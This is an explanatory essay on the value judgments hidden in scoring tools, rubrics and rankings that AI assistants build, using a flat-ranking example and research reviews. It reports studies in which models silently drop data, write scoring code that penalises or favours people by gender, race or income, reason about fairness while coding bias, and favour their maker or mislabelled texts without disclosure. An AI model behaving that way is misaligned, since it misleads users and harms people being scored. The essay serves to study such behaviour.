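# Hidden value choices in the scoring tools, quizzes and rankings that AI assistants build

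## What scoring tools contain and where value judgments enter

A decision aid turns information about several options into a score, a match or a ranking. Examples include grading rubrics, online quizzes that match voters with parties, and spreadsheets that rank job applicants. People now ask AI assistants (AI models that answer a user's request) to build such tools, and an assistant can produce a working one in a single reply. The arithmetic is simple, but the value choices are difficult. These are design choices that depend on what someone cares about and that neither the facts nor the user's request settles.

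### A tool for three flats

Suppose a user pastes the listings for three flats into a chat and asks the assistant for a tool to rank them. The assistant returns a table with a slider above each criterion for changing that criterion's weight.

| Flat | Monthly rent | Commute | Area | Rent score | Commute score | Area score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 50 min | 45 m² | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 |
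| B | 1,200 | 20 min | 50 m² | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| C | 1,050 | 35 min | 70 m² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |

The flats are the options being compared, and rent, commuting time and floor area are the criteria for comparing them. A scale is the rule that turns a raw measurement into a score. On each criterion, the worst of the three flats gets 0, the best gets 1, and a flat in between gets a score proportional to its distance from the worst. For example, B is 5 square metres larger than the smallest flat, and the largest is 25 square metres larger than the smallest, so B scores 0.2 for floor area. A weight is the number by which the tool multiplies a criterion's score before adding the scores together. The assistant has set all three sliders to a default of one third, which applies unless the user changes it.

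The last column follows from one formula:

total score = sum of (weight × score)

Flat C scores (1/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 0.5) + (1/3 × 1) = 0.67 and comes first. Decision analysts call this rule the additive model. It involves "nothing more than elementary arithmetic", according to *Multiattribute value elicitation* (Morton, 2017), a textbook chapter on how to obtain such numbers from people, but using it well takes a lot of conceptual care.

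One reason is that weights act as what Morton calls "exchange rates" between criteria. Equal weights set these rates too, even though they sound neutral. They make the full range of rents (300 a month) worth as much as the full range of commutes (30 minutes) or areas (25 square metres). Saving a minute of commuting is then worth 10 a month, and an extra square metre is worth 12. Compared with A, flat C costs 150 more, saves 15 minutes (worth 150) and adds 25 square metres (worth 300), so it wins comfortably. The user never agreed to those rates, and someone who reads on the train might value a minute saved at 2.

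### Where someone had to choose

The assistant chose the criteria first, and it left out the light, the length of the lease and whether the landlord accepts a dog, all of which the listings probably mentioned. Morton argues that the people making a decision have to discuss and agree on criteria rather than find them ready-made, and that they are often unsure of their own objectives even when the decision matters to them. For *CritLens*, a system that uses a language model to turn product reviews into a ranking tool, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) interviewed a procurement manager who made the same point about printers. For the same batch, a design team needs colour accuracy and a finance department needs fast double-sided printing. The manager's staff had tried giving the reviews to ChatGPT, but the reports were "too generic" and lacked the details the manager cared about.

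The assistant took the ends of each scale from the three flats. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, calls this a local scale. On a global scale, the ends come from the user's experience or aspirations. If the user regards 600 as a wonderful rent and 1,500 as a hopeless one, the three rents score 0.67, 0.33 and 0.5. The gap between A and B shrinks from 1 to 0.33, so with the same weight, rent contributes a third as much to the difference between their total scores.

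Leaving cut-offs out of the tool is also a choice. Analysts sometimes set a minimum on a criterion and drop every option that misses it before scoring starts. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for the British civil service, includes this step. Flat C wins without cut-offs, but a rent ceiling of 1,000 would leave only flat A, and a commute ceiling of 30 minutes would leave only flat B.

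Professional index builders largely agree that weights are value judgments. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for indices that rank countries, says that weights "are essentially value judgements", whichever statistical method produces them. Most such indices use equal weights, and the OECD adds that equal weighting "does not mean 'no weights'". Decancq and Lugo (2008), who compared ways of measuring well-being, also treat weights as value judgments, and stress that weights set the trade-offs only in combination with the scales and the combining rule.

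Adding the scores lets a strength make up for a weakness, as Flat C's living space makes up for its middling rent and commute. The OECD notes that adding is unsuitable if, for example, the analyst holds that no economic gain can make up for a loss of social cohesion. Addition also requires that the trade-off between any two criteria stay the same whatever the level of a third, a condition known as mutual preferential independence. Even with two criteria, adding fails if the value of a change in one depends on the level of the other. Morton imagines a buyer who would use extra floor space for parties in a cheap house, but who in an expensive one would have no money left for parties and just have more floor to clean. A fixed number of points for space can't represent that buyer's preferences. According to the Government Analysis Function's guide, the practical warning sign is a person answering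 "it depends" to a question about preferences.

The two remaining choices, the sliders' starting positions and the wording of the results, are easy to miss because they look like layout. The sliders start at one third, so a user who never moves them gets the assistant's weights, and people often leave defaults unchanged. The top row could read "highest score" or "best flat for you". Worse, C's 0.67 looks twice as good as A's 0.33, and a label such as "67% match" would encourage that misreading. Zero on each scale just marks the worst of these three flats, so only the differences between totals are meaningful. The Government Analysis Function warns officials against the same misreading of its charts.

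### Errors, conventions and value choices

An assistant that asked the user about every number in the tool would be useless, because many of the numbers have right answers and others make no difference to the result.

A factual error is a false statement about the options. If the listing gives a commute of 35 minutes and the assistant enters 53, someone can look it up and correct it without considering anyone's preferences. Such errors can be mistaken for disagreements about values, as the worked example in a British government guide, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), unintentionally shows. Option C scores 40 on the first criterion in one table and 80 in the next two, with no explanation. With the 80, a modest change of weights (from 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent to 20, 60, 10 and 10) lifts C above Option A, by 83 to 82.5, and the guide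 uses this to illustrate how weights can reverse a ranking. With the 40, C gets 75 under the new weights and A stays first under both sets of weights, so the score should be checked before anyone argues about the weights.

Errors of logic, like errors of fact, are mistakes rather than value judgments. Some methods derive weights by comparing criteria in pairs. If rent counts twice as much as commuting and commuting three times as much as area, then rent should count six times as much as area. A user can reasonably hold almost any set of weights, but no set fits comparisons that contradict each other. When Wu and colleagues had a language model produce tables of such comparisons, only 57.3% met the method's consistency requirement.

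A technical convention is a choice that does not affect the comparison. For example, scores can run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, and weights can sum to 1 or to 100. As long as the assistant applies the change throughout, every total changes by the same factor and the order stays the same, so the assistant can pick either option without mentioning it.

The weight on commuting is a value choice. Two people can agree on every fact about the three flats, disagree about that weight, and both be right. Wu and colleagues' software keeps the evidence-based scores separate from the weights, so users can change their priorities without going through the evidence again. The Government Analysis Function has subject matter experts advise on how the options perform and says they "should not express preferences in this role". The preferences come from designated decision stakeholders. An assistant that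 builds a tool from a one-line request both judges how the options perform and supplies the preferences. These are hardest to separate when the assistant rates something directly. "Neighbourhood: 7 out of 10" combines a claim about how quiet the street is with a view on how much quiet matters, and the user cannot recover either from the score.

Using a straight line between the ends of a scale is a borderline case between a convention and a value judgment. The guide with the two scores for Option C treats it as a convention in its "light touch" method, which lets analysts rescale measured quantities linearly without consulting anybody. The Government Analysis Function's guide is stricter and requires stakeholders to understand and agree to the straight line when analysts use it by default on a scale with only its two ends defined. Morton goes further and says that an automatic rescaling "does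 not represent preferences".

The flats support the stricter view. On a straight-line scale, cutting the commute from 50 to 35 minutes adds as much to the score as cutting it from 35 to 20. If a user considers anything over half an hour equally bad, C's commute score drops from 0.5 to 0 and its total to 0.50, still ahead of B's 0.40. But if the same user also finds 1,050 as unaffordable as 1,200, C's rent score drops to 0 too, its total falls to 0.33, and B wins with the weights unchanged. The straight line is a value choice that looks like a convention, and whether it does any harm depends on the options.

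### The same structure in rubrics, quizzes and rankings

A grading rubric is the same kind of tool, applied to essays instead of flats. Brown University's *Why Use Rubrics?* describes a table with criteria down the left side and quality levels across the top. In one way of scoring it, each criterion has a weight and each level has a score. Elon University's *Rubric Handout* (2025) advises teachers to give more points to the thesis, evidence and organisation than to grammar and spelling. This makes sense for a history seminar but would be odd in a beginners' language course.

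The choice of weights can also affect which essay gets the better mark. Suppose one essay scores 4 out of 4 for thesis, 4 for evidence and 1 for grammar, and another scores 3, 3 and 4. The first essay wins by 3.4 to 3.2 if the weights are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, but the second wins by 3.33 to 3 if the weights are equal.

A voting advice application is an online quiz that matches a voter's answers on policy statements with the positions of parties or candidates. The parties are the options and the statements are the criteria. The score on each statement measures how close the party's position is to the voter's answer, so the voter's views affect the scores as well as any weights. The quiz's builder still chooses the statements, the measure of closeness and how to combine the scores.

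| Tool | Options | Typical criteria | Who bears the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ranking | Flats | Rent, commute, area | The user |
| Voting quiz | Parties or candidates | Policy statements | Mainly the user; also the parties |
| Grading rubric | Essays | Thesis, evidence, grammar | The students |
| Hiring rubric | Applicants | Experience, test results | The applicants, and the employer |

The last column matters more than the similarity in the arithmetic. Morton distinguishes a decision maker, who has the authority to commit resources, from a stakeholder, who can affect the decision or be affected by it. One of his examples of a ranking problem is a list of scholarship applicants in order of merit. The person choosing a flat is both the decision maker and the one who has to live there, so most of the problem goes away if the assistant lets that person set the weights. Suppose the landlord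 of flat C asks the same assistant to rank three prospective tenants by income, references and length of stay. The formula is identical and the landlord can set every slider, but giving the landlord those choices solves less of the problem, because the applicants live with the outcome and may never learn that there was a slider for income.

### Two fields that study these choices

Multi-criteria decision analysis studies how to compare options on several criteria at once. Its practitioners usually work in sessions with the people concerned. They settle the aims, list options and criteria, score the options, weight the criteria and add up the results. They then run a sensitivity analysis, which tests how far the result changes when the choices behind it change. To set the weights, they ask how much it matters to move each criterion from its worst to its best level (swing weighting), and they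 distrust questions that ask only how important a criterion is. The British government accepts multi-criteria decision analysis for narrowing down long lists of public projects. However, *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the government's manual for appraising public spending, recommends against simple "weighting and scoring", the method used in the flat tool as the assistant delivered it. The manual says this simpler method lacks an objective basis.

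Researchers have begun to take the numbers from language models. Bina, Luong and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Language Models as Data Sources for Policy Deliberation*, had GPT-4 score local climate policies for a "starter" model, which officials and the public would then revise. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes a procedure by Vahidnia that goes further. It obtains the weights themselves from several language-model instances acting as experts, removes outliers and moves the rest towards the average until agreement stabilises. This agreement is evidence that the instances resemble one another, not that the user would choose the same weights.

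Choice architecture is the way someone presents options, including their order, grouping and defaults. Thaler, Sunstein and Balz (2012), in *Choice Architecture*, use "choice architect" for the person who creates the environment in which people make decisions, and note that its features influence those decisions whether or not anyone notices them. An assistant that lays out a ranking tool is unavoidably a choice architect, because "there is no neutral architecture" (Johnson, Shu and colleagues, 2012, *Beyond nudges*). The same paper reports that product recommendation tools help shoppers find better matches with less effort, but also steer them by making some product features prominent. The best-known term in the field, "nudge", covers only part of what an assistant can do. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, reserve it for changes in presentation that people can easily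 avoid and that remove no options. A slider that starts at one third fits that definition if the user can see it and move it, but a rent ceiling hidden in the code does not, because flats B and C would never appear.

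## What assistants decide without being asked

The flat tool above is an invented example. Researchers have begun to measure how much real assistants decide without being asked and how much of this users notice, but mostly on other tasks, such as planning trips, drawing charts and grading text.

### Tracing a requirement to its author

*I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions* (Kim, Mindel and colleagues, 2026) presents CoTrace, a program that works out from a conversation log who shaped the result. It counts requirements, which are the smallest properties of the result that someone can check separately. If a user and an assistant plan a day in Manhattan, the itinerary is the result and a rest stop after lunch is a requirement.

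CoTrace uses language models to process a log in four steps. It first splits the messages into small actions and labels each one as shaping the goal, carrying out the work or neither. It then lists the requirements and records which message created, revised or deleted each of them. Next, it compares each requirement with actions on similar subjects and classifies the link as direct, implicit or absent. Finally, it adds up the links to calculate the user's and the assistant's shares of the credit. For example, if a user asks for a rest stop only after seeing an exhausting draft plan, the implicit link gives the assistant part of the credit. When the researchers checked sample conversations by hand, CoTrace was right more than 90% of the time.

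The researchers ran it on 638 real conversations from a public dataset: 293 about writing, 177 about programming, 92 about data analysis and 76 about planning. Users did most of the goal-shaping, with models contributing 11 to 26%, depending on the task. But models contributed much more to the details than to the overall aim, supplying 33% of the specific requirements in academic writing, 38% in planning and 47% in data analysis, which is probably the closest of these tasks to building a ranking tool.

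The share of requirements that the assistant creates also depends on how much the user leaves open. Kim and colleagues simulated conversations between a model playing the user and a model playing the assistant. The assistant created 31% of the requirements under ordinary conditions and 70% when the simulated user gave only vague directions. A request such as "Make me a tool to rank these flats" is also very vague.

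These figures don't measure the share of value choices, because many of the requirements that models add are technical constraints or correctness checks, which a user may be glad not to think about. The logs are also old by late-2026 standards. The identifiable models include GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the models behind the Grok and Perplexity conversations are unknown.

CoTrace may also undercount choices that assistants make without mentioning them. In logs where the model worked as an agent, it supplied only 5 to 18% of the requirements, which the researchers interpret as less initiative. Their simulations suggest that unmentioned choices also lower the share. Agents that had to send a message before each action contributed 43% of the requirements, against 25% for agents that could act without one. When an agent writes a weight into a file without mentioning it, there is less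 in the conversation to trace, even though the agent chose the weight.

### What ten users had missed

Kim and colleagues tested whether people know who decided what by having ten participants plan trips, once with an assistant and once with each other. Participants rated their own and the assistant's contributions to the session with the assistant on a 5-point scale, before and after seeing CoTrace's analysis of that session.

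Participants' average rating of their own contribution to carrying out the work fell by 1.8 points. Their average ratings of who had shaped the goals hardly changed, rising 0.2 points for themselves and falling 0.4 for the assistant. Individual ratings for the goals moved more, by 1.0 and 1.6 points respectively, so by CoTrace's count some people had given the assistant too much credit for the goals and others too little.

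The participants' comments are better evidence about hidden choices than their ratings, since seeing CoTrace's estimates on the screen may have moved their second ratings towards those estimates. Nine of the ten said the analysis showed them something they had not been aware of. One agreed with the final plan but added, "I didn't necessarily make the micro decisions". The participants were all frequent AI users planning trips, so the group was unrepresentative as well as small.

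### Two charts with opposite trends

A single unstated choice can reverse a conclusion. In *Vibe Visualizing* (Lee, Ward and colleagues, 2026), 20 people with no training in data or design made charts with ChatGPT. Two of them, P11 and P16, got nearly identical line charts of film budgets and takings over time, but with opposite trends, because ChatGPT had averaged each year's films in one session and added them up in the other.

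Suppose studios release 10 films with an average budget of 50 million in one year, and 30 films with an average budget of 30 million in a later year. The average budget falls, but the total rises from 500 million to 900 million. Both calculations are correct. The average suits someone who wants to know what a typical film costs, and the total suits someone interested in the size of the industry, so the assistant can't pick the right one without knowing what the user wants.

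Lee and colleagues found only three attempts to verify the data or calculations in 60 sessions. P11 said, "I don't really trust it when it comes to complicated graphs", but was not one of the three who tried. Participants' average confidence in the results was 3.7 out of 5. ChatGPT did little to help participants notice its choices, giving only 13 justifications for 178 charts.

Participants who took more control didn't reliably get better results. In 23 sessions participants left most decisions to ChatGPT, and in 37 they specified or questioned some of them. The hands-off sessions had more than twice as many inconsistent analysis decisions per response, but the two groups had similar numbers of design flaws per chart. Every unusable chart came from a session in which the participant took more control. Some of these participants had asked for things that could not work, such as a separate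 colour for each of 700 data points, and ChatGPT seldom objected.

The researchers then sent the 60 opening prompts to Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini justified its choices 15 times, Claude 5 times and ChatGPT 4 times. Claude often left out data points, apparently including outliers, without telling the user. In a ranking tool, leaving out an outlier might remove one of the options being ranked.

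### Rubrics that models write and then apply

*Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studies what happens when a model both writes the criteria and gives the scores. In its framework, GER-Eval, a model first receives a task description, sometimes with examples, and writes a rubric of five to eight criteria, each with a definition and a scale. In a separate stage, models use the rubric to score texts. The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 on dialogue, answers to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries.

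To measure agreement within a model, they compared the scores it gave using only its own rubric with those it gave when it also saw worked examples. The scores matched in 41 to 92% of cases, and in at least 70% for 11 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. This tests whether a model applies a rubric consistently, not whether it would write the same rubric twice.

The researchers had several models apply rubrics written by GPT-4o and Llama, then measured how well the models agreed using the intraclass correlation, where 1 means full agreement and values near 0 mean almost none. For dialogue, agreement was between 0.73 and 0.81 on each of Llama's criteria, and ranged from 0.40 for creativity to 0.78 for depth on GPT-4o's. For biomedical summaries, it was below 0.2 on every criterion in both rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, describes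 the GER-Eval result as significant fragmentation across models, which fits the biomedical summaries but not the dialogue.

The rubrics also emphasised different qualities. For dialogue, GPT-4o's included depth, creativity and humour, while Llama's included fluency and understanding of context. Both lists look sensible, so someone who has seen only one has no reason to notice what it leaves out.

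Weak agreement across models means that a rubric's wording does not fully determine the scores. A score depends partly on how the assistant interprets "coverage" or "accuracy". Asking the same assistant again will often produce a similar number, but that consistency is reassuring only if the assistant interprets those terms as the user does. In the flat tool, the rent scores are arithmetic, so any competent assistant would produce the same ones, but another assistant might not give the neighbourhood 7 out of 10. The models here are older and the task was grading text, so the exact figures may not carry over to current assistants or to choosing a flat.

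### Asking for the same rubric again

The best evidence on repeated requests comes from software. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three separate rubrics for each of 100 programming tasks. Each criterion had a weight of 1, 2 or 3. A second model then used each rubric to score the same four solutions to its task.

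Each pair of rubrics ranked the four solutions in the same order in only 33 to 37 of the 100 tasks. When the researchers repeated the scoring five times with the same rubric, the order never changed in 63 tasks. Rewriting the rubric changed the scores about four times as much as repeating the scoring did.

The three sets of rubrics would have looked alike to anyone skimming them. The rubrics in each set averaged about ten criteria, and the average weight on each of four broad categories differed by at most half a percentage point between sets. The variation came from the particular criteria. Gerek and colleagues did not report how often the top solution changed, which matters most to someone picking only one option.

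*RubricRM* (2026), about a system for judging AI-generated images, also reports differences between rubrics written for the same instruction. Their criteria had an average similarity of 0.76 to 0.80, and the weights on matching criteria differed by about 0.1. Whether such differences matter depends on the options. In the flat tool, moving 0.1 of the weight from area to commuting still leaves flat C ahead of B, by 0.62 to 0.48. But if the assistant omits area and splits the weight equally between rent and commuting, all three flats tie at 0.50.

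There is less evidence on whether the criteria match what people would have named themselves. *Integrating the Analytic Hierarchy Process with Large Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of generating criteria for a decision, using a language model to judge which output came closest to a human list. Dividing the work among several instances of Qwen2.5 came closest in 38 of 75 cases, while giving GPT-4o-mini the whole multi-step procedure in one prompt came closest in 13. These counts only compare the methods with one another, so even the best method may have missed much of what people cared about.

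### Points for gender, race and income

Tools that score people offer more direct evidence of value choices. For *How Reasoning Shapes Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code?*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) had nine open models write programs that score job applicants, college applicants or patients. Each prompt listed the available information, which included both skills or symptoms and attributes such as gender, race and income, and did not mention fairness. The researchers searched the programs for rules that added or subtracted points based on a person's group.

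On average, 64% of the programs treated groups differently based on the attribute being tested. This fell to 40% when the models reasoned before writing the code. Programs for prioritising patients did so most often, at 81% without reasoning and 54% with it. A patient's income or insurance status could therefore affect their place in the queue, even though nobody had asked for it to.

The results varied greatly by model. Reasoning cut the rate from 56% to 7% for Qwen3-32B but raised it from 60% to 64% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. Moving the sensitive attributes from the start of the list to the end of the list lowered the rate from 50% to 44% for Llama 3.1 but barely changed it for Qwen3-8B.

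In one example, a model reasoned that it should avoid disadvantaging any group, then wrote a program that gave an extra point to applicants who were male or from an underrepresented group. Someone who read only the reasoning would have misunderstood what the tool did.

These percentages may not apply to the assistants most people use, because the models were small and listing gender among the inputs may have encouraged them to use it. Reasoning may also have helped less than it appears, because some of the models that improved most also wrote much worse code, and a program that does less has fewer places for a biased rule. CodeLlama's rate fell from 78% to 21%, but its code quality score also fell, from 0.47 to 0.14.

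Models also differ in which groups they favour. *FairCoder* (2025), which introduced the tasks that Sun and colleagues used, reports that most models favoured women and younger applicants in hiring, while preferences by race varied. An employer who changes assistants may therefore unknowingly change which groups its hiring tools favour.

An assistant can also score applicants without building a tool. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) estimates the weights behind such scores by varying details in freelancers' profiles and measuring how a model's ratings change. Repeated runs gave different scores for only 2.48% of profile-project pairs, and the scores never differed by more than one point. So the weights were very stable, but a client would see only the scores.

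### The user's name and the model's own preferences

An assistant may also make choices based on who seems to be asking. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, asked GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 to build 800 websites, changing only the name and age in the prompt. They made ten versions for each combination of task, model and person to tell a real pattern from ordinary variation between runs.

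Age and gender affected what the sites contained, how they looked and how the models wrote the code. Of 120 personal websites that the researchers examined closely, ten had a photo gallery, and all ten were for older people. In the online shops that GPT-4.1 filled with sample products, clothing appeared in 19 shops for young men and in no more than four for any other group.

In a second study, 20 people built personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen said that ChatGPT had personalised its responses, and all their examples concerned content rather than layout or code. The study had no unpersonalised version of each site for comparison, so it cannot show how much personalisation people missed. A similar pattern in decision aids would be a problem because users might notice an odd criterion, which they can read, but overlook a weight or cut-off in the code.

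A model's own preferences can also affect its answers. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) use the title term for cases in which a model's values influence an answer against the user's wishes. In one test, which comes close to setting a weight, a user is considering a less interesting job at another company and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. The researchers measured how strongly the answers endorsed interesting work as a factor, and found that Claude models' answers favoured their maker, Anthropic. Most of the models tested never mentioned a possible bias.

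Scores can shift in the same way. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of texts to grade. One model had written all the texts, but the labels attributed them to different models. Every agent gave higher scores to texts labeled with the names of more capable models, usually without disclosing that the labels had affected the scores. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

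### A repeated-request test

No published study appears to have directly measured value choices in the tools that assistants build for users' own decisions. The closest evidence comes from the programs that Sun and colleagues examined, but these cover a few attributes that most people agree should not count. They provide little evidence about choices on which reasonable people differ, such as how much weight to give commute relative to floor area when choosing a home.

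A simple test would be to give an assistant the listings for the three flats and ask for a ranking tool in each of 100 new conversations, with memory switched off. The researcher would record each tool's criteria, scales, weights, cut-offs and combining rule, note which flat comes first if the user changes nothing, and count how often the top flat changes.

Suppose that in 100 runs, flat C wins 70 times, B 20 times and A 10 times. The winner then differs from the most common winner in 30% of runs, with a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Two users who sent the same request would get different winners 46% of the time (1 − 0.7² − 0.2² − 0.1²). Gerek and colleagues paid 25 cents for a typical rubric, so the 100 runs would cost 25 dollars at that price.

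Factual errors would cause some changes of winner, so the researcher should correct them and recalculate the rankings before counting the changes. To find out which choices cause the remaining changes, the researcher could keep the criteria the same and ask only for new weights, then do the reverse.

The same procedure can test whether the tool varies with the model, the wording of the request or the user's apparent identity. Each version needs its own 100 runs, because a single pair of tools may differ by chance. If flat C won in 70% of runs for a 24-year-old and 50% for a 71-year-old, the 20-point gap would exceed the margin of error of about 13 points.

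The test should include several sets of options, some of them closely matched, because a flat that is cheaper, larger and closer to work than the others will win under almost any weights. It should also include requests from different areas of life, since an assistant might be consistent about flats but not about job offers.

A count of zero would not show that the tool suits the user. If all 100 tools gave equal weights to rent, commuting and area, flat C would win every time. But flat A is better for someone who values a minute saved on the commute at 2 a month and an extra square metre at 3, because C costs 150 more and its extra space and saved time are worth only 105 to them. To detect a choice that is stable but wrong for the user, the researcher would have to ask people about their trade-offs and compare the resulting rankings with the assistant's.

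## Deciding what to ask, what to assume and what to state

An assistant cannot ask about every choice in a tool, so it needs a way to decide which to raise with the user. The rules that AI developers publish for their models are a reasonable starting point.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its public rules, the Model Spec, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgment where their instructions do not cover the situation. For example, a request to rank three flats does not specify most of the scoring tool.

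*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the passage most relevant to the flat tool. In it, OpenAI rejects purely literal obedience, which fails in cases the user did not foresee. It also warns that a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" replaces the user's judgment with its own. GPT may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat that prediction as the user's decision.

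According to Mowshowitz's summary, GPT should cover all plausible readings of an ambiguous request if it can. It should check with the user when they might not endorse the request on reflection, and seek clarification or offer a safer alternative as needed. A slider is one way to cover several readings at once.

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that GPT should approach questions objectively by default. Users can ask it to take a particular perspective, but it should not assume they want one based on its guess about what they would like to hear. So if a user comparing flats sounds fond of flat B, the assistant should not pick scoring weights that make B win.

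The new guidance on memory is harder to apply to a scoring tool. GPT should use what it knows about a user without overgeneralising, overriding the details of the request or revealing private information. Mowshowitz notes that it should work the information in silently or naturally where possible. That does no harm when the model is adjusting its tone, but if an assistant remembers a complaint about back pain and doubles the weight on commuting without saying so, the user gets a different ranking and cannot see why.

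Stating the reason for a criterion can also reveal private information, because people forward tools to others. Loupia (2026), in *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions plutôt que de suivre vos*, describes a user who wants to write to colleagues about changing restaurants. In that example, ChatGPT should not disclose the user's pregnancy, which was mentioned in another conversation. A tool for scoring flats with a criterion called "distance to the maternity ward" would reveal a pregnancy to a flatmate. The assistant could avoid this by asking the user whether to include the criterion before building the tool.

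Much of this predates the reorganisation. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, OpenAI already wanted models to help users make their own best decisions and to avoid steering them with an agenda. The October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already required models to respond to unclear requests with a sensible answer or safe guess if they could, state their assumptions and ask questions where appropriate. The new version adds the guidance on context. It also adds a principle on supporting users in their own understanding and decisions, as Cornelißen (2026) points out in *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*. Mowshowitz considers the old and new versions similar in philosophy and in practice.

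Anthropic (2026) reaches similar conclusions by different reasoning in *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models. Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's final goals and unstated standards as well as the immediate request, and to read instructions neither too literally nor too liberally. For example, someone who wants an essay to flow better probably does not want its argument changed. Anthropic also asks Claude not to assume too much about what a user "really" wants, and to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

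Anthropic also wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives. Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should then fix it that way. To check for manipulation, Anthropic suggests asking whether Claude would be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone. It also says that because Claude talks to so many people, nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This concern also applies to default weights, since an assistant may give the same ones to thousands of people choosing a home.

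These provisions, in both documents, concern how a model should interpret requests, answer and act. They apply only by extension to the weights, scales and cut-offs in a tool that the model builds. A user who doubts an answer can ask a follow-up question in the same conversation, but a tool such as a spreadsheet goes on producing rankings after the conversation has ended, often for people who never saw the conversation.

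The rules also describe intended behavior, and OpenAI concedes that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026). Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about difficult cases. Whether to ask about the weight on floor area is a difficult case, at least in the sense that asking respects the user's autonomy but tries their patience.

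### Four questions about each choice

An assistant can sort the choices in a tool by checking four things about each of them.

1. **Did the request settle it?** "Find me the cheapest flat within half an hour of my office" settles the criteria, the cut-off and the order. Earlier messages count as part of the request. A fact that the assistant can look up needs no question either.
2. **Could a reasonable user choose otherwise?** If not, the choice is a convention or has a right answer.
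3. **Would the alternative change the result?** For most tools the assistant can find out by running the numbers again. It should try the alternatives that real users might hold, since some absurd set of weights will reverse almost any ranking.
4. **How costly is a wrong result?** The cost depends on the money or harm involved, on whether the user would notice the mistake and could undo it, and on whether it falls on the user or on someone else.

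Depending on the answers, the assistant can respond in one of four ways. If the request settled the choice, or no reasonable user would choose otherwise, it can stay silent. If users could differ but the result would stay the same, it should state the assumption in one line, because the result may change once the user adds another option. If the result would change but the user can easily see and correct it, the assistant should build the tool with an adjustable setting. If the result would change and a mistake would have serious consequences or be hard to spot or reverse, it should ask first.

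The boundary between a setting and a question is the least obvious one, and a rough calculation helps:

expected loss from not asking = chance that the user would choose differently × chance that they leave the setting alone × cost of the wrong result

For the user at the end of the previous section, who cares little about space or commuting time, flat C is worse than flat A by 45 a month, or 540 over a one-year lease. Suppose one user in five has preferences like these, and half of them never adjust the sliders. The expected loss is then 0.2 × 0.5 × 540 = 54 per user, which is a lot to lose to avoid a half-minute question.

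The first two numbers are guesses, so the formula is better for ranking possible questions than for justifying any one of them. It can still rule out a question when no possible answer would change what the person does. Decision theorists call the gain from learning something before acting the value of information, and in that case it is zero.

### Applying the test to the flats

| Choice | Could a reasonable user differ? | Would the result change? | Cost of a mistake | Response |
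|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals out of 1 or out of 100 | No | No | None | Stay silent |
| Ends of the rent scale | Yes | No: C still wins on a scale from 600 to 1,500 | Low for these three flats | State the assumption |
| Weights | Yes | Only if rent or commuting gets more than half the total weight | Moderate, but the user can see and move the sliders | Adjustable setting |
| Limits on rent or commuting, and pets | Yes | Yes: a rent ceiling of 1,000 leaves only A | A year in a flat that the user cannot afford or keep a dog in | Ask first |

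The request settled none of these choices. Given the scores, flat C comes first as long as neither rent nor commuting takes more than half the total weight. Equal weights therefore give a user with ordinary, mixed priorities the same top flat as their own weights would, but someone on a tight budget has a reason to move the rent slider.

One question covers the last row: "Is there anything that would rule a flat out, such as a maximum rent, a maximum commute or a ban on pets?" The user can answer it at once, because people generally know whether they own a dog and what they can pay. They are much less likely to know how much weight they give to floor area. This is another reason to ask about limits and put weights in a setting.

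The sorting would be different for a longer list. If there are thirty flats and the user has time to visit five, they won't see any flat ranked sixth or lower, so they can't discover that one of those was better. The weights are then worth asking about too. The assistant could also show which flats would enter the top five under other weights, which might make the question unnecessary.

A different request can also remove the need for questions. If the user had written "I have to live within 30 minutes of the hospital where I work, and I don't care about space", only flat B would qualify. An assistant that still asked about a commuting limit would be asking for something the user had already told it.

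### Applying it to a hiring rubric

Suppose an employer asks for a rubric that scores applicants for a customer-support job on years of experience and a written test. One applicant has ten years' experience and scored 60 out of 100 on the test. Another has two years' experience and scored 90. If the experience scale runs from 0 to 10 years and the weights are equal, the first applicant gets 0.80 and the second gets 0.55. The second ranks higher only if the test gets more than 73% of the weight.

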